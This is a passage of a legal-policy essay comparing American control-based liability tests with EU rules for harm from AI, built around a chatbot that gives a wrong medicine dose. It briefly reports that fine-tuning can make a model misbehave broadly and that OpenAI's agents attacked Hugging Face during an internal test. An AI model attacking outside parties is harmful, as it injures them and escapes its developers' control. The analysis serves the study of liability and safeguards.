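Colorado's law also has a useful alternative to the AI LEAD Act's definition of a substantial modification. It counts a deliberate change if the change creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, whether or not the original developer authorised it. Under a similar test for physical injury, the pharmacy's fine-tuning would count if it created a new danger that the pharmacy should have foreseen. This is better than a test based on whether the provider had invited customers to fine-tune, because an invitation is very weak evidence of who made the model dangerous. But the pharmacy might still escape liability, since it could be hard to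 foresee that training a model on 5,000 correct answers would make it stop asking about kidneys.

Other state laws regulate only the companies that build the most powerful models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares three such state frameworks with a draft bill from the House of Representatives and finds similar duties to publish information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The states cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, while the House draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. These penalties might make a provider more careful, but they go to the government, so they wouldn't pay for the father's treatment.

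The House draft, which Trahan wrote with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan released her liability draft four months later. If Congress passed the override first and it covered statutes like California's, a company sued over an injury that happened before the liability draft became law could again argue that its AI had acted alone.

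## How does European law split duties and liability?

If the father lived in the European Union, two kinds of law would apply to his injury. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to take steps before anyone gets hurt, such as testing a system and keeping records. Public authorities can fine companies that don't. To get compensation, the father would have to sue, either under his country's ordinary negligence rules or under product liability law, which the EU has rewritten for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

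### How a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished service that people use. A company is a "provider" if it develops either one, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on the Act that a business building a system on another company's model may be the system's provider, while the other company remains the model's provider. The pharmacy chain would probably be the legal provider of its assistant from the day the assistant launched, even though the chain hadn't trained the model.

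Many of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they help to decide, such as who gets a job or a loan, and others because they belong to a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. An assistant that recommends a dose for a particular patient may well count as a medical device, but one that only gives opening hours does not. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk in May 2026.

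Under *Article 25* (as published by the European Commission), a business can also become the legal provider of a finished system that someone else built. An employer that buys hiring software becomes its provider if it puts its own name on it, though a contract can leave the provider's duties with the seller. The employer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the software, for example by retraining it to score applicants' video interviews when the seller had assessed it only for reading CVs.

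A change of purpose has the same effect. If the employer subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and writes a system prompt telling it to rank applicants, the employer turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. It then appears to take on a provider's duties, even though it has not changed the model. How closely the chatbot's maker supervised the employer makes no difference under Article 25, though a franchise court would ask about it.

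The original provider stops being the legal provider of that particular system, but it must still help its successor. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original provider to hand over enough technical documentation to judge whether the system complies, disclose its known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid all of these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms might be enough, even though it knows the most about the product.

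A separate rule covers businesses that build their own high-risk system from other companies' parts. The business and each supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this rule covers and introduced fines for companies that break it. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If thousands of strangers have downloaded a company's model, it is hard to see how the company could sign an agreement with each of them.

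Supply chains don't always fit these roles. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that these chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act assumes. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates companies that make models from those that fine-tune them, build them into systems or use those systems, and the pharmacy chain could be doing all of the last three.

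### What deployers owe

A deployer of a high-risk system has lighter duties than its provider. Under *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and assign its oversight to competent, trained people who have the authority to do the job. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used properly, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must immediately report any serious incident, first to the provider. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

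Some of these duties cover only what the deployer controls. A deployer must make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative, and it must keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. A pharmacy chain that held its own logs would therefore have to keep them much longer than OpenAI usually does.

This use of control is more precise than either franchise test because each duty depends on the particular thing a company controls. Nobody has to decide whether the chain or the provider controls the assistant as a whole. The weakness is that a deployer can reduce the records it must keep by choosing an arrangement in which it controls very little.

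Another part of the Act holds providers and deployers to different standards for the same harm. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The Omnibus's preamble adds that providers who keep effective control, for example through a web interface, could follow up on reports of misuse, and that what is reasonable after release depends partly on how the provider released the system.

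### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 26, but it postponed Articles 25 and 26 along with most other rules on high-risk systems. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026 |
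| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI | Since August 2, 2026, with some extra time for older systems that generate content |
| High-risk systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring | December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 |

A chain that opened a dosing assistant tomorrow would have to tell customers that it was an AI, but the Act wouldn't yet require it to have trained staff oversee the answers. Angene (2026) notes in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* that the transparency duties fall on both providers and deployers.

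The delay may last longer for products already in use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new rules start to apply to it is generally exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. If one unit reaches the market by then, later units of the same type are exempt too. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, even redesigns that would make the system safer.

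### When fine-tuning makes a new model provider

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give businesses that build on it documentation covering the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The Act contains no test for when a business that fine-tunes the model takes on these duties, so the European Commission proposed one in its 2025 guidelines.

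A business that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", meaning the danger of large-scale harm that the most advanced models pose. The Commission treats a modification as a sign of such a change if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

That is an enormous amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold for modifying it would be one third of that, or 10²⁵. Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tuned this model on 5,000 answers written by its pharmacists, each 400 tokens long, using each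 answer three times. That would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is nearly three million times higher, so the chain would need about 14 billion such answers to reach it.

If a business modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A business that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the business must also assess and reduce the risks of its new version.

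The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional. A high threshold makes sense for duties such as publishing a summary of training data, which would be expensive for a small pharmacy and of little use to the public. It makes much less sense as a measure of danger, because Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model misbehave widely. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still call such fine-tuning a significant change, but a business reading the guidelines would hardly expect it to.

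The guidelines also leave open who is modifying the model when a business fine-tunes it on the provider's own service. Control of the weights may be an important factor, according to a footnote. The provider or the cloud company usually controls the weights on a hosted service, which suggests that the customer might not become a provider no matter how much training it pays for.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also apply only to the AI Act, so the chain could still be liable for the father's injury even if its fine-tuning fell three million times short of the Commission's threshold.

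### When a wrong dose is a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, governs that liability. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and its developer as a manufacturer. American courts still disagree on this point.

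A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by December 9, 2026. If the father's country missed that deadline, he can't normally enforce the directive itself against a private company. He would have to rely on older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules. A provider might argue in 2028 that a model it released in November 2026 is still an old product. That argument would fail if the provider had substantially modified the model since, because a product modified in this way counts as new from the day of the change. The chain's assistant would come under the new rules if it launched in January 2027, even if it used an older model.

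A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so the standard advice to check every answer would give the chain and the provider little protection.

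They might have more success arguing that a wrong dose is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The father would reply that the software produced the wrong dose by malfunctioning, not by printing something a person had written. He probably has the better argument because the directive expressly covers AI systems, but a court will have to decide.

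Only people, not companies, can sue under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination by itself, so Jake Moffatt's overpriced air ticket and Derek Mobley's rejected job applications would both fall outside it.

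### The chain answers for the model inside its product

The chain developed the assistant, so it is the manufacturer and is liable for the whole product, including any defective component it built in. The provider is liable as a component maker if its model made the assistant defective. The father can sue either company or both. The table shows the likely results, assuming the new rules apply to both companies and he proves the assistant was unsafe.

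| What went wrong | Chain | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| The chain's prompt told the model not to refer customers to a pharmacist | Liable | Not liable if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design |
| The prompt was sound and the model got the dose wrong | Liable, however careful it was | Liable if the model was defective |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's service weakened a safeguard | Liable | Probably liable if the change made the model itself defective, because it consented to the change |
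| The chain ran downloaded weights | Liable | Liable for a defect that was in the weights at release, if the release was commercial |

European law differs most from American proposals in the version where the chain's prompt was sound. Under the AI LEAD Act, the blameless chain could usually leave the case. In Europe it could owe the father his whole loss, say €2 million, for a fault in a model it could not inspect. That is hard on the chain, but it means an injured man does not have to work out which company's part failed. The chain also chose the model and can seek reimbursement from the provider.

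The provider's defence in the first version suits a company that supplies a sound component for someone else's badly designed product. It doesn't fully protect the provider, because a court could find that a model that drops an obvious safeguard on request is itself defective. The defence also applies when the maker of the finished product gave the component maker faulty instructions. A system prompt doesn't fit that wording well, because the chain gives it to the model rather than to the provider.

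The father should be able to prove his claim more easily than in most American cases. Once he shows that it is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if they refuse. If the technology makes a defect or its link to his injury excessively difficult to prove, he only has to show that it is likely for the court to presume it. The companies can then try to rebut the presumption.

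A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. The Omnibus therefore affects liability as well as fines. The AI Act's rules for high-risk medical systems won't apply until August 2028, so before then the father couldn't use a breach of them to show that the assistant was defective.

### Who pays in the end

When both companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable to the father. Another person's mistake, such as his daughter's failure to check the answer, doesn't reduce what they owe him, but his own carelessness might.

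The company that pays can then claim against the other under national law. No contract can limit what either company owes the father, but the directive mostly does not regulate contracts between businesses. If the provider's liability cap is valid under the national law that governs the contract, a chain that paid the whole €2 million might recover only a year's fees.

The directive lets a small software company have its customer agree not to seek repayment if the company's component proves defective. A ten-person firm that sold the chain a dose calculator could use such a clause to avoid ruin, and the father could still collect from the chain. Large model providers don't qualify for this protection and would have to rely on whatever national law allows.

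Foreign providers create a further risk for European businesses. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A chain that brought in an obscure foreign model might be liable as an importer as well as a manufacturer. Nobody can sue the makers of free, open-source software that they supplied outside any commercial activity, so a business that builds such software into a commercial product is solely liable for its defects.

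### Control of a product and control of a business

Under the directive, control means power over a product, whereas in the franchise cases it meant power over another business. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's changes or additions. This control mainly determines how long the manufacturer is liable for its own product, so it matters even where the other business did nothing wrong.

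As in Pennsylvania, a power counts even if the company never uses it. A manufacturer that can update a product is still in control of it even if it sends no updates, and it can be liable for defects that arise after the sale from its software or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider that hosts a model can nearly always change it. If a hospital reported triple doses in March and the father fell in April, the provider could hardly argue that the model had left its control at release, although the AI LEAD Act leaves room for that argument.

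The directive's idea of control is closer to the specific control test, since it concerns the thing that caused the harm, so Domino's rules about fingernails would be irrelevant. But the directive requires much less control than the Oregon court did in the Domino's case. The provider only has to be able to alter the model, even if it doesn't direct how the assistant answers questions about tablets.

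Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change qualifies only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. The hazard requirement is an improvement on the AI LEAD Act, which doesn't require the change to make the product more dangerous.

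Fine-tuning on the provider's own service is normally within the provider's control, because the provider consents to it. It is less clear whether changes to downloaded weights are. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible or by failing to forbid it, but a licence that expressly allows anyone to modify a model looks more like consent. If a court took that view, a company that published weights could be liable for changes made by strangers, which seems too harsh when it can neither see nor reverse them.

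A business that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part its modification didn't affect. A business that put new brakes on a bicycle could do this if the defect was a crack in the old frame. This would be much harder to prove for a model, because the effects of fine-tuning can spread so far.

The directive also has a counterpart to apparent agency that is easier to use because the victim needn't have relied on the brand. A company that puts its name on a product, or lets somebody else do so, can count as the manufacturer. Naming the model's provider in small type probably identifies it only as the maker of a component. But if the provider allowed the chain to advertise the assistant under the provider's brand, the father could treat the provider as the manufacturer of the whole assistant, even though he never saw the advertisement.

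Providers would still gain something by giving up control, because a company that publishes weights and can't update the copies is less exposed to liability for defects that arise later. It remains liable for defects present at release, so it gains less from giving up control than a franchisor does.

### The rules the Commission dropped

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

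The agent attacks of 2026 revived the argument over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. On October 22, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk", not innovative, and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

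Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. She said the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet". *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also considers the Act sufficient to deal with autonomous agents.

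The division is only partly between left and right. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German MEP from Kokalari's political group, was among those pointing to gaps in the law. Voss has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

Kokalari has a point that lawmakers should see how existing rules work before adding more. But the AI Act does little to compensate people harmed by AI, since the fines its AI Office collects go into the EU's budget. The phone charger is also an imperfect example for the other side, because the new product liability rules already treat defective software much as van Sparrentak wants.

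Her demand about testing addresses a real gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a business, during an internal test, before OpenAI had put anything on the market. The directive doesn't cover harm from products not yet on the market or harm to businesses, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to prove negligence under national law. The withdrawn proposal might have made that easier. It would have helped the father less, because he can already sue both companies without proving that either was careless.

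## Is control the right basis for dividing responsibility?

Control matters far more to the father's claim against the provider under the American franchise cases than under the new European rules. Which approach is better depends largely on how well control identifies the company that could have prevented his injury.

### Control and the power to prevent harm

A company that can prevent an injury should have a reason to do so, and having to pay for the injury provides one. If the chain deletes the prompt's instruction to refer customers to a pharmacist, making it pay for the resulting injuries encourages it to restore the instruction. Making the chain's cash register supplier pay wouldn't have this effect, because the supplier can't change the prompt.

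*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the economic version of this argument from Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm (the chance of an injury multiplied by its cost) most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. The book criticizes current law for making this mistake with AI agents, since a person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the faulty memory component that caused the error is not.

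Someone can therefore have formal control without the power to prevent harm. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) doubt that human overseers can catch most errors, because they can't read every output, rare mistakes seldom show up in a sample, and people often react too late. Suppose the assistant triples the dose in one answer out of 10,000, and a pharmacist checks 500 answers. She has only about a 5% chance of seeing the mistake, even if she is formally in charge.

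Kretschmer and colleagues, writing while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, wanted liability to be the main way of regulating AI. They would divide it between developers and deployers partly according to the source of the harm. For example, a model's data may be out of date, or somebody may have manipulated it to change the model's answers. It is sensible to establish what went wrong before asking who was in charge. But while an outdated list of drug interactions is easy to trace to the chain, a model's tendency to sound too confident may come from several stages of training.

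Herbosch adds that victims also differ in how much control they have. A driver chooses to use a self-driving car, but a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved in his treatment. The father is more like the patient than the driver, so there is little reason to make him bear part of the loss to encourage him to take care.

The case for dividing responsibility by control is strongest when control means the practical ability to prevent a particular harm. It is weaker when control means supervising another business, because a company could then reduce its responsibility by supervising less.

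### Would providers stop looking?

*Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) argues that vicarious liability gives organisations the wrong incentives. An organisation usually doesn't have to pay for the wrongs of independent contractors, so it has a reason to avoid direct control, even where control would be an efficient way to make people careful. It also has a reason to hire contractors who are too poor to pay damages, since the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on them.

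Franchise lawyers give advice that fits this theory. After a Texas appeals court ruled against the franchisor Massage Heights in 2023, JD Supra's *Franchisor 101* advised franchisors to check whether their training responsibilities amounted to excessive control. After the Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in 2025, Lewitt Hackman's *Franchise 101* still advised franchisors to make sure that neither their contracts nor their conduct gave them control over franchisees' hiring.

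Elmore (2018), in *Franchise Regulation for the Fissured Economy*, argues that franchisors give franchisees personnel standards and business tools without checking whether franchisees obey employment law when using them. He cites David Weil's comparison of government investigations at fast-food outlets, which found that franchisees' outlets were 24% more likely to break wage and hour laws than comparable outlets owned by the franchisor. Where investigators found violations, franchisees' workers were owed about 50% more in back pay. Half of the top twenty brands had no violations in the outlets they ran themselves.

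These figures suggest that the brands knew how to comply, but they don't prove that fear of liability stopped them from supervising franchisees. A franchisee also has to pay royalties and may have no lawyer. Underpaying staff saves a franchisee money, whereas nobody profits directly from telling a customer to take three tablets.

#### What monitoring is worth

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million injury, which is an average of $20,000 of harm a year. For $6,000 a year, the provider could monitor the assistant's answers for dangerous advice and halve the risk. The monitoring is worth having because it would prevent an average of $10,000 of harm a year, but whether the provider has an incentive to do it depends on the liability rule.

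| Liability rule | Provider's cost if it monitors | Provider's cost if it doesn't | Chain's cost with monitoring | Chain's cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider bears the whole loss, but only if it monitors | $16,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Provider bears the whole loss either way | $16,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Provider always bears 30% | $9,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| Provider bears nothing either way | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

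If the provider is liable only when it monitors, it saves $16,000 by not monitoring. If it is fully liable either way, monitoring saves it a net $4,000. If it bears 30% of the loss either way, monitoring would cost it $6,000 and reduce its share of the loss by only $3,000, so it would have no financial reason to monitor. Its share would have to exceed 60% for monitoring to save it money overall.

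But under the 30% rule the chain would save $7,000, so it could pay for the monitoring. Any payment between $3,000 and $7,000 would leave both companies better off. In theory the chain could also get the provider to monitor under the first rule, by paying it $16,000 to monitor the assistant and take on the whole liability. That deal would be much harder to make, because the provider would have to insure the chain against a $2 million loss, and providers' standard terms do the opposite. Under either deal, the chain would also need to know whether the provider was monitoring.

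#### A formal model of the bargain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this kind of bargain mathematically. One provider serves several competing businesses. It decides how much to invest in safety, and each business then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. A business's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

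Here k is the amount of safety data the business collects, and n is the amount the provider collects, including an allowance for the model's original safety. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a particular trade less well than the business's own. A larger β means that extra data reduces accidents faster, and b measures how much accidents cost before that training. No amount of training can remove the remaining cost, a.

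In the basic model, only the businesses pay for accidents, but the provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model. It may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. But competition generally pushes the businesses to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy then moves part of the businesses' existing liability to the provider. Investment in safety doesn't change, and neither do profits, because the provider charges higher fees. The provider and each business bargain over what is left after all accident costs, and that total is the same however the law divides the costs. Adding new liability, however, increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents, but can reduce it if training can't, because everyone then has less profit to invest.

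If real markets worked this way, courts could worry less about dividing liability between the companies and more about making them pay enough in total. But the result depends on strong assumptions. Tsoy assumes that the businesses are alike, that each negotiates its own fee and, in this version of the model, that each also agrees with the provider on how much safety work it will do. Tsoy also assumes that AI is useful but not so useful that it drives rivals out of the market, excludes catastrophic risks, and assumes that no business avoids liability by going bankrupt. A pharmacy with three shops that accepts standard terms online negotiates neither its fee nor its safety work, so the legal split still matters there.

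#### Removing the penalty for safety advice

The Texas courts have given one answer to the worry about supervision. According to Buchalter's *Massage Heights Franchising v. Hagman* (2025), the safety guidelines in the franchisor's operations manual did not create a duty of care. Under a similar rule, a provider could tell pharmacies how to test their assistants without becoming liable merely for giving that advice.

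This reply is incomplete because, as the last row of the table shows, the rule removes the penalty for helping but doesn't give the provider a reason to help. Monitoring still costs the provider $6,000 and doing nothing costs it nothing, so it will monitor only if the chain pays. The chain should be willing to, since it would save $10,000. But the Texas case concerned guidelines, and a provider that reads conversations and blocks some answers is doing far more than giving guidance. A court might treat that as control, or as a promise to protect customers.

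A stronger reply is to stop making liability depend on supervision. Elmore would use apparent agency and misrepresentation law to hold franchisors liable for what they lead franchisees and workers to believe. Emerson would place more responsibility on trademark owners, partly because customers rarely know the difference between a franchisor and a franchisee. He also proposes a duty, enforced by the states or the Federal Trade Commission, to monitor what appears on a franchisor's website. *Resolving the Catch 22* (2007) argues that vicarious liability for sexual harassment would give franchisors a strong incentive to introduce uniform practices instead of relying on each franchisee's own. Lawmakers could pair such liability with a defence for companies that met set requirements, so that good supervision would reduce their risk.

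Brand-based theories don't transfer well to AI, because the pharmacy's customers may not know whose model they are using. A duty to monitor transfers better, at least for models the provider hosts. The provider can correct or withdraw a hosted model whether or not it reads the logs. If a court asked what the provider could reasonably have done, the provider would gain little by not reading them.

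The provider could still give up the ability altogether by publishing the weights. In Tsoy's model, total investment in safety is generally lower when businesses use an open-weight model and no provider adds to their investment. But publishing weights has benefits that the model doesn't measure, and a company may do it for reasons unrelated to liability.

### Proving control without the records

The father would also have trouble proving what the provider controlled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that nobody in the supply chain fully understands how the system works. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a term from earlier work by Cobbe and others, "accountability horizon", for the point beyond which a company can't see. The chain deals with the provider but probably doesn't know who supplied the provider's training data. The father may not even know who the provider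 is.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) compares AI with conventional supply chains, where separate parts and backups help companies find, isolate and correct a failure. A carmaker can remove a suspect brake and test it on a bench, but nobody can do the same with the part of a model that answers questions about missed tablets.

A rule based on control makes this problem worse, because the father has to prove facts about the provider's systems. If the provider denied having any practical control over the answer, he would need logs and test results that the provider holds to show otherwise.

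Courts can order a company to hand over large numbers of records. In copyright litigation described in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a court required OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. The court accepted OpenAI's own tool for removing those details, so the company being sued both held the evidence and redacted it. A similar sample might help the father show how often the model gave other people a wrong dose. It would be much less useful for finding his daughter's conversation, and he would struggle to pay experts to analyse millions of others.

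Shifting the burden of proof to the provider would help claimants. European courts can already presume a defect in some cases. An American legislature could similarly require a provider that hosts a model to prove that it couldn't have prevented the harm. Good records would then help a provider defend itself, and one that had kept none would have difficulty doing so. The rule would be unfair to a provider that had deleted its logs because a customer or a privacy law required it, so it would need an exception.

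#### How jurors assign blame

Even with good evidence, jurors may misjudge who was responsible. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors online. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system.

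Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a check on both cases, 36% put some of the blame on the AI in at least one of them. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share. Some of that increase is expected, because removing the AI's share and scaling up the others makes each of them larger. But in 27% of the responses, the victim or the user gained more than scaling would explain.

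One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the blame being redistributed was that of its own product.

Participants' comments suggest they disagreed about control. One blamed the AI for deleting data without checking with anyone and cleared the company because it wasn't directly involved. Another thought the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. A provider's lawyer could encourage the first view by stressing how independently the model acts.

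The weight-loss case is the closest to the father's. A user got a diet plan from an AI for a friend with earlier kidney problems, and the friend was hurt after ignoring advice to see a doctor. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they put an average of 64% of the blame on the friend. The father should fare better, because he ignored no such warning and the researchers wrote their case so that the company did not contribute to the harm. But his lawyer would have reason to worry about how jurors see people who take advice from a chatbot.

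The study can't show how a jury would divide blame between the provider and the chain, because it generally treats the developer and deployer as one company. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two corporations can settle the split by contract, but that is true only if both can pay. The participants also heard no arguments from lawyers and didn't discuss the case with other jurors.

### When the responsible deployer has no money

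Dividing responsibility by control may assign it to a company that can't pay. Suppose a start-up with $50,000 runs the medicine assistant instead of the 300-shop chain. It can't lose more than $50,000, so a 1% annual chance of a $2 million injury costs it only $500 a year on average. Monitoring would save it $250 a year, but under the 30% rule the provider needs at least $3,000 to make monitoring worthwhile, so the start-up has no financial reason to pay that much. The injury therefore stays twice as likely as it should be, and the father may not recover most of his loss.

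*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of companies that deploy AI agents. Each company bears only a fraction of the cost to society when its agent fails, and the smaller the fraction, the less it spends on checking the agent's work. For the start-up, the fraction is 2.5%. Checking also produces knowledge and tools that other companies can use, which gives each company another reason to leave the checking to others. The paper predicts that where companies have to pay for failures, those with enough capital to absorb the losses will have an advantage. That would probably favour the 300-shop chain over the start-up, even if the start-up had the better product.

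Large companies can also protect their assets from liability by keeping them in separate entities. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) cites the view that limiting liability is the main reason for creating several corporate entities. The chain could put its assistant in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing, and if liability depended only on who configured the model, the father would then have almost nothing to collect.

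A defender of control can reply that lack of money is a separate problem, which could be solved by measures such as requiring deployers in risky trades to carry insurance. This reply is fair if the insurance covers harm caused by AI. Insurers would also have their own reasons to ask about monitoring before setting a price.

The alternative is to make the provider and the start-up jointly and severally liable, so that the solvent company covers what the other can't pay. The provider would then bear $1.95 million of the loss. Monitoring would cost it $15,750 a year on average, including the remaining risk, while doing nothing would cost it $19,500. It would have reason to monitor and to choose its start-up customers carefully, though some small deployers might then lose access to the best models. The provider can also be the missing party, which is why the AI LEAD Act would sometimes make the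 deployer liable in its place.

### Making each company answer for the whole loss

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an injury that a court can't divide into separate parts. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally hold each careless defendant liable only for its own share but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. An AI exception would follow that pattern. Europe already makes companies jointly liable for defective products.

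In the last part of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested the common worry that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company so that it had to pay everything. Some participants learned about a rule with a threshold, where a small change in the percentages of fault could greatly change who paid, and a calculator showed them the financial effect of their answers. Only 10 of their 258 responses crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned about rules without one. Joint and several liability made findings in the victim's favour an estimated 0.6 percentage points more common, though the true effect could plausibly be as large as 7.5 points.

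Most participants therefore seem to have been honest, but the few who crossed a threshold rarely mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it became liable for everything, by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. The researchers also didn't tell participants who could afford to pay. Real juries don't usually hear that evidence either, but jurors in the father's case would recognise the name of a leading AI company.

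Colorado has chosen to divide the loss instead. It has replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. In some discrimination cases involving automated decisions, the new law will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This is fairer to a company that contributed very little, but a victim may not be fully compensated if the other company is bankrupt.

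Some American courts and statutes use a compromise, in which the remaining parties share a bankrupt party's portion according to their own fault. Suppose damages are $2 million, and a jury finds the father 10% at fault, the provider 30% and the bankrupt start-up 60%. If the provider owes only its own share, the father gets $600,000. Under full joint liability, he gets $1.8 million. Under the compromise, he and the provider divide the start-up's portion one to three, so he gets $1.5 million. The compromise seems the best of the three when the victim was partly careless. When he wasn't, the provider is the only party left to take the start-up's share, so the result is the same as under joint liability.

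These methods don't help if nobody was careless. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that their proposal would be expensive for small developers and deployers and might slow innovation. They think better incentives to prevent and insure against harm would justify these drawbacks, but their experiment didn't measure either effect.

### Charging whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

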